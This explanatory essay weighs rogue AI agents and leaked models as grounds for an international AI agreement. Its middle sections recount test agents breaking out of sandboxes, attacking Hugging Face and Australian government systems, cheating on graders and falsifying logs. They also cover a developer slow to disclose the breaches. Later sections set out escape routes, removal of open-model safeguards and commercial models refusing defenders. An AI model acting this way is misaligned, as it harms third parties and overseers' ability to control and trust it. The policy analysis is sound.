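# Rogue AI agents and the spread of dangerous models as arguments for an international AI agreement

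## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

An international AI agreement is a commitment between governments about how they, or the companies under their laws, build, test, release or use artificial intelligence. It can range from a promise to warn another government when something goes wrong to a treaty that bans whole classes of AI system. Supporters of such an agreement point to two dangers. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have acted outside their developers' systems without permission. Capable AI models also spread between countries through publication, theft or imitation, and end up with people whom neither the developer nor its government controls. Supporters argue that if no country can protect itself from these dangers alone, governments have to act together. Sceptics doubt that national measures are so weak, or that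 rival powers would sign and keep an agreement strong enough to matter.

### Models, agents and sandboxes

An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its many small processing units. When training ends, the weights are in effect the model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

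A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so today's frontier model will be an ordinary one before long. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the chips and processing used to train and run models. Some developers keep a model's weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter the resulting open-weight model. A model's abilities can also spread without its weights through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Leakage is any spread of a model, or of its abilities, to people or countries beyond the control of its developer and its home government.

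A public AI product is more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes inputs and outputs. In many products that software includes a filter against harmful requests, but someone who copies the model's weights doesn't get the filter.

An AI agent uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue a goal, with little or no human oversight. Unlike a chatbot that recommends a flight, an agent can open the airline's website and buy the ticket. An agent that writes and runs code can also break into computers if it is capable enough, so developers want to test how well it can do this before they release it. They run these tests in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the system can reach, often by cutting it off from the internet. But software enforces those restrictions, and software has flaws. *How OpenAI Lost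 Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Headlines called the agent "rogue", a word some specialists dislike. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) treats it as another unhelpful anthropomorphism. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward objects that the agent did what OpenAI had asked of it, by cheating. That is a good objection to the idea of a machine in revolt, but the word can still be used in a narrower sense. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes consequential actions in the world that neither its developer nor its user authorised. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's motives, if it has any. The agent fits it because OpenAI had set its models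 a test, but nobody had authorised a break-in at another company.

Containment means keeping an agent or model from causing serious harm outside the place where it is under control, or ending such harm once it has begun. It can fail to different degrees. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, uses a scale that starts with "deviation", which is harm that people can easily contain. In bounded loss of control, the next level, the damage is severe and containment is difficult but still possible. Strict loss of control, the top level, is permanent. Booth describes the July breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited, which probably puts it near the bottom of the scale. Much of the argument for an agreement depends on the upper part, where the evidence consists of forecasts.

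### How the question came back

An early proposal came from the AI developer OpenAI, whose *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) called for an international authority to inspect and audit any AI project above a threshold of capability or compute. Its model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for an AI Safety Summit and declared many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes these efforts as mostly disjointed and reactive. In New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive,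 Sam Altman, was still saying that the world urgently needed something like the IAEA for AI.

The July incident made the question more pressing. In September Amodei (2026), who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, named the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons to slow the improvement of AI; the other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Within days Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, drew the same lesson for their own profession. AI became the central topic of the UN General Assembly's annual debate,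 according to People's Daily's *AI“越界”？* ("Is AI 'crossing the line'?", 2026). Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to accept it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

### The five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument for an agreement has five premises:

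1. AI agents can act without authorisation and do harm in other countries.
2. Dangerous models, and the abilities that make them dangerous, spread across borders.
3. No country can contain either danger alone.
4. An international agreement would reduce the risk by more than it costs.
5. Governments can reach such an agreement and can check that the others are keeping it.

Premises 1 to 3 establish only a need, and premises 4 and 5 are required to show that an agreement would meet it. A reader can accept the first three and still expect every remedy to fail. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column carried by the Irish Times, comes close to this position. It recommends a disarmament treaty on AI between the United States and China and also predicts, without contradiction, that the attempt to regulate will in all probability fail.

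Premise 3 is easy to overstate. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* supports it with an episode that began in December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok started producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, some of them minors. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, and Britain, France and India opened inquiries or demanded reports. None of these countries could act for the others, and xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal.

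Grok was neither a rogue agent nor a leaked model, so the case bears on premise 3 only by analogy. It is also partly evidence against the premise, since the countries with a law did change what the company offered on their territory. But the analogy may understate the problem, because a government can order a company to block a service like Grok and has no similar way to stop an intruding agent or a downloaded file. *Signals in the Noise* cites a comparative analysis which found national approaches insufficient because competition pushes each country to relax its precautions. The analysis found one historical model for governing powerful technologies with both civilian and military uses, a non-proliferation regime with norms of use, and concluded that AI fits even that model badly.

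A need for cooperation across borders is also not automatically a need for cooperation between governments. *Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks, a specialist on technology in the United States and China, as saying that cyber vulnerabilities do not follow state borders. The title shows that this point can support a case against leaving the matter to states. Amodei's plan puts two steps before any global one. First, each company admits outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He adds that the steps need not come strictly in order, and that some forms of cooperation between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

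Both sides of the comparison in premise 4 are large. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But the delay would also postpone the models' benefits, which he expects to include cures for most major diseases. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that this is why most proposals would limit AI development only temporarily. States would also give up some freedom of action in a field where their view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in most others.

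Premise 5 claims both that governments can reach an agreement and that compliance with it can be verified. On the first claim, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), takes up verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its commitments, and contends that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. The two claims are in tension because more intrusive inspections make verification more certain but make governments less willing to admit inspectors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key issue whether any restriction on the most advanced AI can be verified and, if so, whether states would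 accept the monitoring. Finke assumes a pessimistic case in which nobody can force a great power to comply and its main reason to keep its word is to protect its reputation.

### Why rogue agents and leakage can call for different remedies

The rogue-agent argument concerns harm that no human intends, while the leakage argument concerns harm that a person or another state may well intend. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between malfunctions and malicious use when they classify AI risks. Supporters of an agreement often conflate the two kinds of risk, which is a mistake because a measure that works against one can be useless against the other.

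When Hugging Face was attacked, it went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. If the victim and the developer in the next such case were in different countries, the victim would want the attack to end, and so, almost certainly, would the developer and its government. But they would lack information about whose agents these were and who could switch them off. A duty to report incidents quickly, with a known contact in each capital, would help a great deal, and common rules for sandboxes might prevent some attacks.

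Suppose a criminal group downloads an open-weight model from abroad, retrains it until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and uses it to attack hospitals. Calling the developer achieves little, because the developer cannot recall a copy from somebody else's computers and the people running the model do not want it to stop. Earlier measures, such as testing the model before its weights were published, might have helped, and so might ordinary police work against the group. But the police may be no help if the group works for a government.

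States' interests also differ between rogue agents and leakage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that no state gains when a rival loses control of its most advanced AI, so even adversaries have some common ground on rogue agents. But leakage benefits a country that obtains a model it could not have built, and that country may see little reason to help close the route through which it got the model. Premise 5 is therefore probably easier to defend for rogue agents than for leakage.

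The two dangers make each other worse. Someone careless can run a leaked model as an agent, and any new copy could give rise to a rogue agent. But each argument needs its own evidence. The July incident does not prove that models leak, and a crime committed with a stolen model would not prove that agents act without orders.

### What "agreement" can mean

Proposals range from a telephone line to a ban. In rough order of ambition:

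- Incident notification: governments warn one another when an AI system does harm across a border, within 24 to 48 hours in Just Security's version.
- Shared standards: governments hold their developers to the same safety tests, security measures or outside evaluation.
- Prohibited uses or capabilities: governments rule out particular things that AI may do or be able to do, as the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged them to agree by the end of 2026.
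- Limits on pace: governments restrict how fast capabilities advance, and development continues.
- A halt: governments stop the development of more capable AI, for a fixed time, until some condition holds, or for good.

A limit on the pace of AI development is easy to confuse with a halt. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm this. OpenAI's 2023 proposal included a limit on how much frontier capability could grow per year. Finke's limit is a cap on the compute used to train a model. Finke notes that even a cap below the usual level would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models.

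Each kind of agreement needs its own argument for premises 4 and 5. Notification requires little effort and no inspectors, so governments could plausibly manage it soon, but it begins to work only after an agent has escaped or a model has done damage. A halt would address the danger at its source, but it would give up the most benefit and require the closest monitoring of other countries. In the same text that proposed an inspectorate, OpenAI doubted that a halt could work, writing that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

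## Rogue AI agents and what they have done outside their developers' systems

An agent counts as rogue only if its actions were consequential and neither its developer nor its user authorised them. This excludes several things that newspapers sometimes describe as rogue AI. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank, the user has authorised the break-in, so this is misuse by a person even if the developer forbids it. If an investor lets an agent trade shares and it loses the money, the investor authorised the trades and regrets only the result. A billing program that charges customers twice has an ordinary fault, because a programmer wrote the instruction it carries out. In contrast, OpenAI's agents came up with the steps they took against Hugging Face in July 2026 themselves, while pursuing a goal.

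A victim can't see these differences at first. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the break-in as the work of an attacker. The company could tell that an autonomous agent had carried it out, but did not know which model the agent used, or whether somebody had removed a commercial model's safeguards or was running an open-weight model. Five days later it turned out there was no attacker in the usual sense. A government in the same position might well suspect a hostile state.

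The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has a scale for how far a loss of control has gone, from Level 0 (the normal operation of an AI system) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of the means of control). IST uses "indicator" for a type of worrying behaviour, such as deception, manipulation or taking resources without permission, and "indication" for a documented case of it. Incidents reach Level 2 when they move from a test environment into systems in real use and several indications point to the same indicator. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the incidents known by early August at this level, because in all of them agents had taken resources without permission.

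IST adds that the behaviour appeared in deployment and not only in testing. This uses "deployment" loosely, because every incident it reviewed began as a test and only the affected systems were in real use. A Level 2 rating also does not show whether anyone could still have stopped the agents, and the case for an international agreement depends heavily on whether they could.

### The attack on Hugging Face

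In OpenAI's hacking test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a particular weakness and must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by exploiting only that weakness. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Many of the tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation and without internet access, but they found flaws in shared software that let them leave messages for one another and reach the outside world.

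The best account of what followed comes from outsiders whom OpenAI let into its offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data and credentials, though Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts.

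Most of the agents had already worked out their flags using a shortcut. They had read the published description of the test and concluded that a grader would look through their records and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

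Alan Woodward objected to the word "rogue" on the grounds that the agent did what OpenAI asked, by cheating. But permission to pursue a goal does not cover every means of reaching it. A clerk told to get a contract signed may not forge the signature. The instructions restricted the agents to one weakness in one program. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking a third party was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but still focused on the goal. Another stopped because its task did not extend to Hugging Face, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Under the definition, that message authorised nothing, because it came from neither the developer nor the user. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the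 board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It used AI to search its own security data, but commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards did not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly, and OpenAI connected the two the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true, but the later timeline shows that one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the shared software until it failed, and the staff who repaired it did not realise what the messages meant and restarted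 the tests.

OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. If that result holds up in practice, much of the danger came from how OpenAI ran the test, which OpenAI could fix without anyone else's agreement.

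The outside investigation had limits. The investigators, who were unpaid, spent six days on the premises and could not question the main model. They had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. Some of the attacking agents had also learned to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. Any future inspector who relies on a developer's logs will have to account for the possibility that agents have falsified them.

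### Cases at Anthropic, Google and a British institute

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Anthropic's model Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Each time, Claude's task was to find a flag on a fictional company's network, and its instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

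In four runs the fictional company shared its name with a real one. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, broke into the real company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. It recognised in each run that the system was real but continued. In another run Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry from which programmers download code. It had reasoned that this would be an attack on the real internet and "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that everything around it was staged. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used. In the third case an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

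All three cases count as rogue, because the definition depends on what the developer and user permitted, and Anthropic permitted no attack on a real company. If permission depended instead on what an agent has reason to believe, much of this behaviour would have been permitted. Anthropic had authorised Claude to attack simulated machines, had wrongly told it that all the machines were simulated, and had set no limits on where to look. The cases are also not equally strong evidence. Anthropic regards them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. The company has an interest in that explanation, but it fits the third case reasonably well, though it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour badly.

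The earliest break-in dated from April, and Anthropic found the cases on 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July, except for one it could not reach. None of those it reached had noticed a break-in. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

Google was slower to make its own case public. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, reports that Google's models hacked other companies in May, which Google discovered in July. The public learned of it in mid-September from the Wall Street Journal.

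The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own on 4 August. It had given its test agents internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. According to IST's summary of the report, the agents took 17 unauthorised actions, 15 of them by an agent running on Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm. IST still considers this the most worrying of the cases it reviewed, because the agent set out to manipulate a person without anyone suggesting it.

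The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. According to Hashim, the research group Transluce found signs of OpenAI agents trying to hack websites as early as 6 March and as late as 16 September, by which time OpenAI had already published its account of the lessons of July. How many of these incidents count as rogue depends on how "consequential" is interpreted. For example, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) mentions agents that copied data from the US securities regulator without permission from their trainers. The data were public, and it is unclear who, if anyone, was harmed.

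### The Australian case

The breach of Australia's Medicare system is the clearest example of harm across a border. It is also the best documented, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence in parliament after a senator asked for it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on this correspondence.

OpenAI asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent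 had seen patients' records.

No one noticed the breach for almost two months. OpenAI found it while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face affair, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and, as far as Hashim could establish, did not mention it. OpenAI waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address it keeps for security tips from the public.

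The email arrived at 2.42 am. Agency staff found it the next day in a routine afternoon check of the inbox, began testing the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. On 14 September another OpenAI executive had met senior Australian officials, again apparently without mentioning the matter. On 16 September OpenAI published a new policy of prompt disclosure and disclosed several incidents, but not this one. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of it nine days after the email arrived.

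Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September while in New York for the UN General Assembly. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported the next day that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, was still investigating.

By the time OpenAI apologised on 29 September, the list of affected bodies had grown to include the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. The company said it had held back from notifying the government in August because it wanted to give a full account. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes Kwon as saying that it is better to inform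 "even with partial information". Kwon also said that keeping the technology safe would take a collective effort by like-minded countries. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company would have given notice within days.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the number of Australian government websites from which agents had taken data had risen to at least five, and that OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents did things nobody intended. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not written.

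| Incident | Break-in | Developer finds out | Developer tells the victim | Public finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | from 11 July | 19–20 July | by 21 July | 16 July, from the victim |
| Anthropic's three cases | from April | 24 July | 27 July (one victim not reached) | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google | May | July | – | mid-September, from the press |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, from the prime minister |

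For about 55 of the 84 days between the Medicare breach and the email, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. For the other 29, it knew and said nothing. A duty to notify, whether in a treaty or a national law, could have shortened only the second period. Shortening the first would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely. Australian agencies added to the delay by taking nine days to pass the message up. Kwon called the breach "not super sophisticated", which suggests that a human hacker could have used the same weakness and that Australia had good reason to fix it with or without AI.

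### Whether anyone could have switched the agents off

The Australian case shows that an agent in one country caused trouble in another, but it doesn't show that one country was unable to stop it. Whether a country can stop an agent depends partly on where the agent is running. An agent's commands can take effect anywhere, but the model that produces them needs powerful computers, which someone controls. When OpenAI's agents were sending commands to Hugging Face's servers, the model behind them was, as far as anyone knows, still on computers that OpenAI could turn off.

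OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, and afterwards deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. Most of the attack had faded by 19 July, because many of the runs had ended on 12 July and Hugging Face had been removing the intruders. The agents had used an account on one outside service to relay their traffic and an account on another to store data, so part of their operation was on other people's computers. They had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Neither amounts to an escape by the model, but an agent that administers its developer's computers is worryingly close to controlling whether it can be shut down.

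Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. The tests ran on machines separate from its sensitive internal systems, and Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of the cases. But once the malicious package was on the public registry, it ran on strangers' machines regardless of what Claude did next, and the registry's automatic security, not Anthropic, removed it.

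In the Medicare case, nobody needed to shut the agent down, because it had finished its work weeks before OpenAI looked, and the company found no sign that it had kept any access to the portal. Google's case is the least documented, but nothing in Hashim's account suggests that the models ever left Google's control. The British test agents could use the internet freely, but they too were working inside the institute's own experiment.

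So the developers could have ended every one of these incidents, but mostly they did not know the incidents were happening. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies, so one government had the power to order the agents they were running to be shut down. The incidents are good evidence that agents can do unauthorised harm in other countries, but much weaker evidence that no country can contain the danger alone, because the United States probably could have contained these agents with better rules for three companies. Australia could not have, which gives it a reason to want a promise from the United States, but getting one needn't involve a treaty with China.

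### What a lasting escape would take

If an agent kept running on computers abroad, its developer could shut down every machine it owned without stopping the agent. The developer's government could not send police to another country's data centre, and the government there might not know the agent was present, or might prefer to study it rather than stop it.

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides such an escape into four parts: obtaining money or computing power, getting hold of the agent's own weights, installing them on new computers, and keeping the agent running there for a long time. Models from early 2025 could do many of the individual tasks but not the whole escape. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models struggled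 to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

Those models are now old, and the incidents of 2026 are in some ways better evidence, since the computers were real and nobody had arranged them as a test of replication. They point in different directions:

- Money was still an obstacle in one case. Mythos 5 tried several ways of paying for a phone number, failed at all of them, and made do with a free email account.
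- No developer has reported that an agent took a copy of its own weights, although OpenAI's agents reached secret credentials for the company's cloud services.
- Computers were easier to come by. The agents gained control of dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and before that they had established themselves in an application that a customer of another cloud company, Modal, was running.
- Nothing lasted. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days and involved many short sessions, but it lost its leading agents when their runs ended, and no others replaced them at the same scale.

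An agent might not need to take its own weights with it. It could leave behind ordinary malicious programs that keep spreading by themselves, as computer worms have done since the 1980s. It could use stolen accounts to buy answers from a commercial model, though the provider could cut it off. Or it could download an open-weight model and run it on hijacked machines. That model would be less capable than the agent itself, but no company could recall it. These routes are easier than a full escape, so they are probably more likely to come first.

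### The forecast of a lasting swarm

In his September essay, Amodei points out that the July agents did little economic damage, and he thinks they mainly lacked the capability to do more. He worries about a swarm with the same disregard for instructions and much greater skill. He writes that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

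Amodei's warning should be read only as a worry with a date. He gives no probability, and he does not estimate in this passage how skill at hacking turns into control of machines that other people are trying to clean. He also assumes that the next swarm will behave about as badly as the last one. Developers have reasons to prevent that, and some means of doing so. OpenAI has cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned and says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian agent. In Amodei's favor, he has seen unreleased models that his critics have not, and he was writing about a danger that his own company's products share.

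In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also judged the company's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that its own methods would have revealed a higher risk.

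The two judgements are more compatible than they seem. METR was describing the summer of 2026 and Amodei was describing 2027, and both treat lack of ability as the main thing preventing a misbehaving swarm from causing a disaster. If they are right, METR's reassurance will stop being valid as the models improve.

Models have since gained part of that ability. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, had never taken over the network. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the safeguards were off and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access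 at the start than the institute had intended. Nobody was defending the network either, whereas real companies have defenders, as Hugging Face did.

After breaking into networks, a botnet of the kind Amodei describes would also have to survive weeks of effort by every large technology company and several governments to remove it. No published result comes close to that. The December test does make it harder to believe that a lack of hacking skill will hold rogue agents back for long. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. If an agent running on a downloaded copy of an open model goes rogue, the company that trained the model can't shut it down.

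## How dangerous models cross borders

Leakage is the spread of models or their abilities beyond the control of developers and their governments. It can be deliberate, since a company that publishes its model's weights gives up control as completely as one whose weights are stolen. Selling a foreign customer access to a hosted model under her own name does not count as leakage, because the developer can see her requests and close her account.

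Most leaked models are no cause for alarm. Premise 2 is about dangerous ones, so it needs some standard of danger.

### When a leaked model is dangerous

A sensible standard for how dangerous a model is compares what people can do with it to what they could already do without it. A model that explains how viruses infect cells adds little to what a good library offers, but one that lets an untrained person do the work of a team of experts adds a lot. This matters most when the work can hurt many people at once, which is why hacking and biology are the usual test cases.

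Cybersecurity specialists watch for whether a model can build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, from start to finish without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do this for sophisticated exploits, in April 2026. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has since done something similar to the web browser Firefox. Firefox's programmers publish the repair for a flaw before the repaired version reaches users, so anyone can study the repair and work out the flaw. In an October 2026 experiment listed in *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working one-click attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly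 $1,000 each.

The evidence on biology is more limited, because nobody can ask amateurs to make a dangerous virus and count how many succeed. Testers use questions and planning tasks instead. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology, and it refused none of SaferAI's hacking or sensitive biology tasks. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. These results don't show that the model's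 answers are enough to make a pathogen, which also requires materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

A warning also helps more with software flaws than with diseases. Programmers who learn of a flaw can often fix it within days, but a vaccine takes months to develop at best, and then health services have to get it to people.

### Publication of the weights

Only a model's developer, or its government if the law gives it the power, can prevent the publication of the model's weights, and only before they are released. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 before releasing them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced a two-week delay to test the model and strengthen its controls, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

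After releasing a model's weights, a developer loses most of its ways of dealing with misuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. These measures all require the model to run on computers that the developer controls.

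Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this is one safeguard that does travel with the weights, because it is part of them. But people who have the weights can train the model further and change this behavior. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. Its testers did not even need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. When it refused a task, they asked again a few times and it complied.

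Z.ai's two-week delay therefore gave little lasting protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains from that comparison, but the conclusion about the delay doesn't depend on Anthropic's numbers. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open models, but noted that people who run it themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

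The largest open models need a server with several specialised chips, but anyone with a credit card can rent one. Governments might keep some control by watching the companies that rent out these servers, but only for a time, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Running costs are not a major barrier either. In July 2026 AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

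### How long closed models stay ahead

If the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, the lag between closed and open models is the time the world has to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

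The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. So if every Chinese company had kept its weights secret, there would still have been open models, but the best one would have been about three months further behind.

The lag seems to be longer in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months before October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. GLM-5.3 scored 160, which is above GPT-5.4 from March (157) and below two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). They add that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

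| Estimate by | Date | Lag overall | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months | – |
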